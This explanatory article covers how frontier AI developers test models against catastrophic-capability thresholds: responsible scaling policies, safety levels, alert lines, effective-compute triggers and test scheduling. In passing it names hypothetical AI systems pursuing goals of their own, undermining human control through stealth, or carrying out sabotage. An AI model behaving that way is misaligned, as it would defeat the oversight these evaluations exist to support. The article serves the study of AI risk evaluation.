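# Routine capability testing of frontier AI models, and how developers show that a model is far below a danger threshold

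## What a routine capability check is meant to show

Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) repeatedly test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The main worries are help with chemical or biological weapons, destructive cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over the work of AI research. Developers usually have some protections in place already, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse, and keeping outsiders away from the model's files. A routine check is meant to show whether the model is still weak enough in the dangerous areas for these protections to suffice.

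A routine capability check covers only a few extreme harms, so it does not show whether a model is safe overall. A model can pass the check and still give bad medical advice or repeat slurs.

### Thresholds and standards

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which the safeguards in force stop being adequate. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats crossing a threshold as a sign that the risk is meaningfully higher if nothing changes and that the safeguards need an upgrade. One of its thresholds concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of mass casualties.

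A threshold describes what a model can do, whether or not it will do it when asked. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still have the knowledge, and a thief with a copy of the model could train the refusals away at little cost. Anthropic (2023) therefore based its levels on a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of what it refuses to do.

A safety standard is the set of deployment and security safeguards that applies to a model. Deployment safeguards govern how customers and staff use the model, and security safeguards protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic numbers its standards and calls them AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms. At ASL-2, the baseline in the 2025 policy, Anthropic trains models to refuse harmful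 requests and maintains security that would probably stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, the deployment safeguards have to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the security has to hold against organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but it does not have to hold against a state that singles out the company.

The threshold determines when stronger protection is due, and the standard specifies what that protection consists of. Without a threshold, a company could put off the precautions indefinitely, and it needs a standard so that reaching the threshold requires a specific response. Pairing them also lets a policy require only the protections that a particular capability calls for. Under the 2025 policy, a model able to do all the work of a junior AI researcher would require the ASL-3 security safeguards and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing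 goals of its own, but that capability alone would not require the ASL-3 deployment safeguards.

The biosafety analogy is weaker at the top of the scale. People can study the pathogens that require the strictest laboratories, but the higher ASLs concern systems that nobody had built when Anthropic wrote the scheme. In 2023 the company therefore defined only the current level and the next one, and promised to define each further level before it trained models that needed it.

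### Origins in September 2023

The idea of tying safeguards to tested capabilities came from ARC Evals, a non-profit group, now called METR, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, the group proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. It said a good policy would set limits, name the protections needed, lay down testing procedures, commit the developer to a response if models reached the limits before the protections were ready, and let outsiders verify all this. Anthropic had published its first policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and credited the framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were then developing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* links such company frameworks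 to later regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would halt if tests revealed dangerous capabilities and continue if they did not, so both groups could accept the arrangement without first settling their dispute. METR added the condition that the evaluations be sufficiently accurate, and most of the later difficulty comes from that condition.

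Anthropic's first policy committed the company to tests that would trigger somewhat below the level of real concern. If a model triggered a test and the next level's security measures were not ready, training would pause. If no test was triggered, training continued. In October 2024 Anthropic reversed this default. According to its record of changes, the company dropped tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so the absence of a triggered test was no longer enough to continue as before. Fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger far too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one beforehand.

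### The decision rule of 2024 and 2025

Under the revised policy, Anthropic first runs a quick test of whether a model is notably more capable than the last one that went through a full assessment. If it is not, the earlier finding stands and no more testing is necessary. If it is, the company does a full assessment, with the complete set of tests and expert analysis, and tries to establish that the model is unlikely to reach any relevant threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".

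Post-training enhancements improve what a model can do after its main training, through extra training on a narrow task, better prompts, or software that lets the model use tools. Anthropic counts an enhancement as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could apply it without confidential information or a large custom-built system. The finding therefore has to cover the model both as it is today and as a competent outsider might soon enhance it.

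If Anthropic determines that the model is sufficiently far below the thresholds, the ASL-2 standard continues to apply. If it cannot show this, it treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold, so it moves to the ASL-3 safeguards and runs a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. If the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, the company must find interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's responses or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those measures fail, it must withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which half of the standard it cannot meet.

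A rule-out is a finding, backed by evidence, that a model has not reached a threshold. The margin is the distance between the threshold and the most the model can be shown to do. A rule-out with almost no margin would be a poor basis for leaving safeguards unchanged, since a modest improvement could overturn it within weeks. This is why the policy refers to models "sufficiently far" below a threshold. If a model falls just short of one, the policy allows Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, to restrict further training until the stronger safeguards are in place.

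Suppose, for example, that a developer decides its safeguards would no longer be adequate for a model that could break into a well-defended company network without human help. It builds twenty practice networks of increasing difficulty, the last few of which resemble real, well-defended company networks.

One model breaks into only the three easiest networks, a task a student could finish in an afternoon. The engineers give it better tools, let it try hundreds of times and train it on similar exercises, and it breaks into one more. They read through its attempts and find that it stops following its plan after a dozen steps. The model is far below the threshold and the engineers understand why, so they leave the safeguards as they are.

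Another model breaks into fourteen networks and fails on the six hardest. But the test software crashed on two of those six, and on another the model stopped one step short. Better tools recently raised a similar model's score by several networks. This model hasn't been seen performing the dangerous task, but nobody can show that it would still be unable to do so in three months. The result is inconclusive, so under Anthropic's rule the developer upgrades its safeguards.

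A third model repeatedly gets into all twenty, and outside specialists confirm that the hardest ones were realistic, so the model has crossed the threshold. The developer upgrades its safeguards here too, and has to examine whether the model is near the next threshold.

The rule therefore treats a model with inconclusive results the same way as one found to be dangerous. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that there might be a substantial period when it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. The use of ASL-3 safeguards therefore does not establish that a model is dangerous, because the developer may have adopted them only because it could not make a good case that the model was not.

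### Why the burden lies on showing absence

A test that finds no dangerous ability does not necessarily show that a model is far below the danger threshold. In the invented case, the model that could barely manage a student's exercise and the model that came within a step of success both score zero on the six hardest networks. A developer that tested only those networks could truthfully report that neither model had displayed the dangerous ability, but would have learned nothing about how far either model was from having it.

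A single clear success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure has many possible explanations besides inability. The model may have refused, the tools may have broken, or the testers may have been worse at drawing out its best performance than a determined attacker would be. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it was not possible to put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. If that is right, no number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks an ability, and a developer has to argue from several kinds of evidence that the model is unlikely to have it. Low scores are therefore not enough under the 2025 policy, which also requires Anthropic to explain why the tests came out as they did, check that the results reflect the model and not the design of the test, and show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get useful help from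 the model either.

It also makes sense to choose the stronger safeguards when in doubt, because the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model is far below a threshold, a dangerous model will have only light protection, and nobody can recall its weights once they are stolen. A developer that upgrades its safeguards unnecessarily spends money on security it did not yet need and blocks some legitimate users.

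Requiring a developer to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability can produce constant false alarms, which METR worried about from the start, because doubt is easy to raise. As models improve, more and more of them will have inconclusive results, including some that pose little danger, and each one will burden the developer. The requirement could also be too lax, because its strictness depends on the word "sufficiently", to which the policy attaches no number. Anthropic's 2023 policy had aimed for a fixed buffer between its tests and the level of real concern, but the company dropped the buffer in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions of how large it needed to be. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, so the burden of proof gives protection only to the extent that they are willing to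 find the evidence insufficient.

### Why the check has to recur

An obvious reason to repeat capability checks is that a new model may have dangerous abilities that earlier models lacked. Progress in general is fairly predictable, but the arrival of any particular skill is not, as Anthropic's chief executive told governments at a summit in Britain in November 2023 (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He asked them to imagine a car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost. A manufacturer could not then rely on last year's inspection. Similarly, a developer cannot infer from a new AI model's smooth gains in general ability that its dangerous abilities have not changed.

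Models already in use can also become more capable, even when their weights stay the same. Better software for connecting a model to tools, or a better way of prompting it, can raise its success rate. Further training on a specialised task can raise it more. METR counted all of this as "scaling", alongside building larger models, and Anthropic's quick screen applies to existing models as well as new ones. Anthropic leaves headroom in its assessments because, in the months after testing, customers may modify a model through the company's fine-tuning products, or thieves may steal and improve it. A rule-out therefore holds only for a limited time, which depends on how fast these improvements accumulate.

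The point of comparison can also change. Anthropic defined its 2023 levels by the risk a model adds to what people could already do without advanced AI. A model that needed ASL-3 protection might later need only ASL-2 if, for example, defences against biological attack improved. But Anthropic did not count other developers' equally dangerous models as a reason to relax protections, since every developer could then cite the others and standards would fall across the industry.

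### The position in late 2026

By late 2026, the question for the leading models was whether they were far below a higher set of thresholds. Anthropic had put its ASL-3 protections into force in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, commits the company to maintain or strengthen those protections for models that could help novices produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The thresholds still to be ruled out concern a model that could stand in for the world's few leading specialists in designing new weapons, or one that could replace the company's whole research staff or sharply accelerate AI progress. Rule-outs had become harder to make even before the July version. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its newest model had not crossed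 the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but called a confident rule-out increasingly difficult and dependent on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. The company now publishes periodic Risk Reports on whether its models have crossed each threshold, and it presents the full safeguards for each threshold as recommendations to the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow unilaterally. The rewritten policy keeps the distinction between a model that has shown no dangerous ability and one that is demonstrably far from having it, but failure to demonstrate that distance no longer triggers a fixed upgrade to the next numbered standard.

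## Turning a threshold into something that can be tested

Developers state their thresholds in ordinary language. One of Anthropic's, for instance, depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to build weapons. To test for that, someone first has to describe the harm, including who these people are and how much help would count as significant. They then have to find the step at which most attackers now fail, choose a safe task that resembles it, and set a score that would cause concern.

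### From a threat model to a score

A threat model is a specific account of who could cause which harm with a model, and by what steps. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses threat models to identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, and sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for one of those paths.

Developers don't set a threshold for every imaginable harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is a plausible path to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not already have been able to cause it in the same way with tools from around 2021. Finally, OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.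 It lists nuclear capabilities as a research subject without a threshold because much of the necessary expertise is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk. A developer may therefore consider a harm important and still set no threshold for it.

For biological weapons, the threat model might be a small group with undergraduate training in biology that tries to make and release a known pathogen. OpenAI divides such a project into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The group has to complete all five, so its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances at each stage.

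Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four stages. At the remaining stage, its laboratory work keeps failing and nobody can tell why, so its chance there is only 2%. Its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.8%. A model that made the four easier stages certain would raise this to only 2%. A model that only raised the hard stage from 2% to 40% would raise it to about 16%. Testers therefore learn most from measuring help with the hard stage. This assumes that the stages are independent and that the experts have correctly identified where novices fail. If the experts are wrong, the developer will measure help that has little effect on the group's overall chance.

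Asking volunteers to make a pathogen to see whether a model helps would be irresponsible, so developers use a proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. For example, testers could describe failed experiments with harmless organisms and ask the model what went wrong. Specialists wrote OpenAI's biological tests, which include questions about troubleshooting laboratory processes. Explaining a failure in writing is easier than fixing it at the bench, so a high score doesn't prove that a novice could succeed with the model's help. A low score is more informative, provided the model performed as well as it could, because a model that can't diagnose failures on paper probably can't guide a novice through them.

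The testers still need to choose a cutoff score. Suppose working biologists average 60% on the troubleshooting test and students with internet access average 25%. The developer might set the cutoff at 50% before it tests the model. A score of 30% would then support a rule-out, and a score of 55% would call for closer study. If the cutoff were 30%, the developer might spend months investigating harmless models, and if it were 90%, the developer could overlook a model that already outperformed most of the biologists.

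Developers should set the cutoff score before running a test, because people can find an excuse for almost any result once they know it, especially if they hope to release the model next week. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but they aren't binding. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, before deciding whether a model has crossed the actual threshold.

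### The thresholds in force

OpenAI has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and the safeguards must be in place during development. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Despite the name, its level for biological weapons is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level, because it concerns help for attackers with low to medium resources.

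OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025 and may soon change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document dating largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it classified a model as Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*.

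| Area | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
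| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Lets a well-resourced team do without one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
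| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation | High: has the effect of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, or fully automates any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost |

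The companies use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Fixed baselines help developers detect gains that build up over several models. If developers compared each model only with its predecessor, ten small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single test showing a significant difference.

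Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold includes much of its own threat model. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19, and the team building it might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The definition also specifies the bottleneck, the scarce expertise of perhaps a few hundred people. A tester can therefore test whether the model supplies that expertise, although nobody can run the whole project as an experiment.

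Automated research is different because the developer can observe it in its own work. Google DeepMind may use its record of accelerating research as evidence. It reasons that an attacker may put far more work than the testers into extracting weapons help from a model, whereas no other group is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. But acceleration can be observed only once it is under way. OpenAI's Critical level has a "lagging indicator" of this kind, which is met when progress like that between its o1 and o3 models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If that hasn't happened, the company knows it hasn't crossed this line yet, but not how far away the line is. Estimating the distance requires evidence about what the model can do, so OpenAI also counts a research agent of superhuman ability as a "leading indicator".

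Some thresholds have no close equivalent at other developers. Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added tracked capability levels to catch less extreme risks sooner (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated version of *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). One of these levels is for a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic has a related threshold for AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences.

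### Alert lines

Testing directly for a threshold can be slow, and for a novel weapon it is impossible. Developers can instead test for an alert line, an easier level of ability that a model should reach before the threshold. If the harder ability depends on the easier one, a model that lacks the easier one must lack both, just as someone who can't run five kilometres won't finish a marathon. A model that passes the alert line may still be below the threshold, so passing shows only that the model needs closer study.

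Anthropic's best-known alert line began as a threshold. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models able to copy themselves, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had concluded that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not require ASL-3 protection. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards but no automatic upgrade.

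The benchmark for this checkpoint was software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A junior researcher's projects last weeks or months and include many programming tasks of about this length. A model that can't do these tasks can't automate the researcher's job, so developers can use a few short tasks instead of a test that lasts months.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment. It can base these thresholds on test scores, expert opinion or other information. When a model reaches one, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If progress speeds up and a threshold no longer gives enough warning, the company may adjust it or test more often.

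The developer may also update the line if a model has reached it but is still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable, since the original line may have been too easy to reach. But moving the line would also suit a developer that wanted to avoid a burdensome response. Outsiders can only judge the change if the developer publishes the old line, the new one and its reasons.

An alert line is useful only if something happens when a model crosses it. OpenAI's framework once had "low" and "medium" levels below High, but the company removed them in 2025 because they played no part in carrying out the policy. Indicative thresholds now partly replace them. If a model scores below these thresholds on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not at the High or Critical level and recommend no further action.

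### When the easier ability does not come first

The shortcut fails if a model can acquire the dangerous ability without the supposed precursor. People often acquire abilities in a predictable order. For example, someone who can't write a short program can't run a large software project. AI models have less familiar strengths and weaknesses, and they may manage something people find hard while failing at something people find easy.

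A test may also require a model to act more independently than a real attack would. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and objects to its reliance on automation. Models might make human attackers far more effective before they can carry out attacks alone. A developer whose precursor test looked only for attacks without human help would then find nothing, even if the model was already helping criminals a great deal.

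The biological example has the same weakness. A model that loses track halfway through planning an entire harmless laboratory project might still help with a weapon. The group in the threat model can do its own planning and needs help only when an experiment fails, which the model may be good at providing. A precursor has to be a skill the model would need even when working with the attacker, because the attacker can often make up for what the model lacks.

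A model that can't complete an eight-hour programming task might still speed up AI research by trying thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that raise a score. The checkpoint would miss this because it is based on the assumption that research will continue to consist of the tasks people do now.

Developers can partly check the assumption with existing models. If every model that solves the harder exercises also solves the easier ones, the order looks reliable, but a single exception is a warning. Nobody can confirm the final step, from the hardest safe exercise to the dangerous ability, until a model has that ability. It is therefore safer to use several different precursors and to rely on the shortcut only when a model clearly fails all of them.

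Once leading models pass an alert line, a developer can no longer use it to show that they are below the threshold, and has to find a harder precursor or measure the threshold more directly. Anthropic acknowledged in its July 2026 policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, but it did not define any.

### Numbers and descriptions

A threshold can be a score on a named test or a description of what a model could do in the world. A numerical threshold is easier for outsiders to check, and a developer can't quietly reinterpret it after seeing the result. But its usefulness depends on the quality of the test, and developers keep finding better tests.

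In the first year of its policy, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks it had specified for measuring autonomy with tasks that it considered a stronger test of the same two-to-eight-hour benchmark. It admitted in October 2024 that, on one reading of the policy, it should have amended the document before making the change. A threshold that describes a capability instead of naming specific tests avoids this problem because it remains valid when the tests change, but it leaves the developer to decide whether its evidence fits the description.

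Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a threshold precisely. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. These are different because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of improvement.

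The distinction matters because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, so doubling the rate of progress means something like an 81-fold gain in a single year, not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic made a further change in July to resolve another ambiguity. If new ideas became harder to find, progress without AI might slow to half its former pace, while AI tools made up the difference. Research would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend could well continue without speeding up. The decision fits its aim of catching the start of runaway improvement. It also means that a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing this part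 of the threshold, although a model able to replace the whole research staff would still cross the threshold.

Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It contains several numbers, including the doubled pace, a cost limit of five times that of human researchers, and a comparison with the fastest progress over at least three model generations. No test produces these numbers directly, so someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and judge whether automation plausibly explains the difference.

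Anthropic has made its novel-weapons threshold more specific. In March 2025 the threshold described a model that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to match its threat model better, and the July policy focuses on whether a model can replace scarce specialists. This gives testers a clearer idea of which skills to examine, but not of what score on those skills would meet the threshold.

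Critics can reasonably object that such wording makes a policy more subjective, because two careful people could reach different conclusions from the same results. Anthropic accepts that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good risk assessment, but says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It would prefer outside bodies to judge whether a developer's argument is good enough.

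This reply is convincing about tests that a company must write into its policy years ahead. But a developer could still choose its tests a few weeks before assessing a model and record which scores would worry it. Without such a record, an outsider can't tell whether the developer judged the evidence fairly or adjusted its standards to fit the result. OpenAI's indicative thresholds show that a company can set thresholds in advance and still leave the final decision to people.

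The other two developers face similar complaints. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a partial return to numerical thresholds. Its *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company favoured basing shared thresholds on perplexity combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. If the model gives the correct next words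 of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For example, a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute and track it from one model to the next. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, InfoCom reported. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. And perplexity has no direct connection to a threat model. A developer could infer from a falling value that a model is generally more capable and needs a closer look, but not whether it can explain to a novice why an experiment failed.

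## Deciding when to test

Developers need a signal, such as a fall in perplexity, that a model has changed enough to be worth testing again. A full assessment takes weeks of expert work, so they can't repeat it after every small update. But if they wait too long, their last assessment describes a much weaker model than the one in use. The early policies tied the decision mainly to effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as additional training compute.

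### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By itself it is a poor guide to progress, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Effective compute accounts for these improvements by measuring how much computation the old methods would have needed to get the same result. If a company doubles its training compute and its improved methods make each operation as effective as two of the old ones, effective compute rises fourfold.

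The company can't observe the gain from better methods directly, so it estimates the gain from performance. It first trains models of several sizes with the old method and measures how well each predicts text it has not seen. The results usually lie close to a smooth curve, called a scaling law, which shows how much computation the old method needs to reach a given quality of prediction. The company then measures the new model, uses the curve to find how much computation the old method would need to match it, and compares that amount with what the old model used.

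In 2023 Anthropic gave cross-entropy loss as an example of a suitable measure. This is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. A common form of the curve is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. The company chooses A and α to fit its results. If the old model has loss L₀ and the new one L₁, effective compute has grown by the factor

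K = ((L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/α)

In an invented example, α is 0.15, the old model's loss is 0.50 above the floor E, and the new model's is 0.40 above it. K is then 1.25^6.67, or about 4.4. If the new model's loss were 0.41 above the floor, K would be about 3.8. A difference of 0.01 in loss would therefore determine whether a rule that requires testing at 4x applies.

The choice of test material also matters. By 2025 Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. An average can hide uneven gains, so a model that became much better at biology but hardly better at programming might stay below 4x, even if biology was the concern. Anthropic called how to measure effective compute an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

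Google DeepMind also relied on scaling laws in its first framework, published in May 2024. It roughly estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Developers often enlarge a model and its training data together, so compute rises with about the square of the model's size, and 6 times the compute corresponds to a model about 2.4 times as large (the square root of 6).

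### The first triggers and how often they fire

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It suggested that higher safety levels might require tests at every doubling. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, called for evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In October 2024, Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

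A compute trigger fires more often when the developer's models improve faster. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a trigger set at a k-fold increase fires every 12 × ln k ÷ ln g months. The table shows this interval for four assumed growth rates. The ninefold and 81-fold rates are the normal and doubled paces from the example in Anthropic's 2026 policy.

| Assumed yearly growth in effective compute | 2x trigger | 4x trigger | 6x trigger |
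|---|---|---|---|
| 9x (compute 3x, algorithms 3x) | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 15x (compute 5x, algorithms 3x) | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30x (compute 5x, algorithms 6x) | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 81x (double the 9x pace) | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

At fifteenfold annual growth, a 2x trigger means about four rounds of tests a year, and a 6x trigger means about three rounds every two years. The main advantage of a compute trigger is that the schedule adjusts to faster progress without a change to the policy. If algorithms began to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the intervals between tests would shrink by about a fifth.

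The table is based on smooth growth, but a large part of a model's gain can come from a single training run. Suppose a run lasts 100 days, uses computation at a steady rate, and ends with a model at sixteen times the effective compute of the last one the company assessed. The unfinished model matches the old one's effective compute after about six days and reaches 4x, the trigger for testing, on day 25. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic hoped to complete the testing and the resulting decision within about a month. Thirty days after the trigger, on day 55, this model would be at 8.8x. Under its first policy, Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x so that training could continue during the tests.

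Unfinished models are also hard to test. They may fail at tasks the finished model could do, because they have not gone through the later stages of training, which can be slow and expensive. In 2023, Anthropic committed to fine-tuning unfinished models before evaluating them. It also said it might fully fine-tune them at high safety levels, to reduce the risk of underestimating their capabilities.

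### Which model to compare with

A trigger also needs a baseline. Suppose a company has fully assessed model A and uses a 4x trigger. Its next model, B, has three times A's effective compute, so the company skips the full assessment and relies on its finding about A. Model C has three times B's effective compute. If the company compares C only with B, it skips the assessment again, although C has nine times the effective compute of A, the last model to be fully assessed. One more such step would bring the gap to 27x. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the company could reach 9x in about ten months and 27x in about fifteen without triggering a full assessment.

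Anthropic's quick screen under the 2025 policy avoided this by using the last fully assessed model as its baseline, so model C would count as a 9x increase and need the full set of tests. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also compares a new version with the last checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that was fully assessed.

Anthropic's 2026 policy uses a looser comparison for analyses published between its regular reports. The criterion is whether a new model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks the company has already analysed publicly, whether in a Risk Report, the system card released with a model, or elsewhere. A short analysis in a system card could therefore raise the starting point. Drift would be less of a problem if every such analysis were thorough, but the rule for choosing the starting point does not require a full assessment.

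### What compute triggers miss

In 2025, Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, one that has completed the first, general stage of training. The measure therefore excludes later improvements. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs", and that it had built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep pace.

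Suppose a developer trains an existing model to work through problems step by step before it answers. The underlying pretrained model is the same, so its effective compute hasn't changed, but the new version may diagnose laboratory failures that the old one could not. A developer could even produce a stronger successor with less total training compute by putting more of its effort into the later stages. A rule based only on compute would not require a new assessment in either case.

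Calendar triggers are a rough way to account for improvements that effective compute doesn't capture. Anthropic required a new full assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, regardless of any change in effective compute. It used calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate the effect of these improvements. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time.

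A fixed testing interval would protect least during the kind of acceleration that developers most want to notice, because more change builds up between tests when progress speeds up. Over six months, effective compute grows about 3.9x at a yearly rate of 15x, and 9x at a yearly rate of 81x.

### The late evaluation of 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had let its teams refine their elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, and had produced better evaluations. The company concluded that the deadline was too tight because it had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive tests and better methods. Its new policy doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

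Rushed tests are a serious problem because their errors tend to make a model look safer than it is. Testers who run out of time may miss the prompt or tool that would have let the model succeed. Anthropic admitted in the same review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it believed there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities.

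Critics of the longer interval objected that the new commitment was also less definite. Anthropic promised to run its quick screen "routinely", without specifying how often. A full assessment came due after six months of improvements, and the company then had about a month to finish it, so completed assessments could be seven months apart. That gap may have been acceptable while models were far from the thresholds, but a result from half a year ago is weak evidence about a model close to one. Testing every final version before release would give more recent results, but each day of testing would delay a product, and testers would again be under pressure to rush.

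A three-day delay is also a weak reason to double a deadline. Anthropic could have measured the three months from the start of one round of testing to the start of the next, so that uncertainty about how long the tests would take didn't affect the deadline. It could also have kept a simpler test every three months and done the most demanding work less often.

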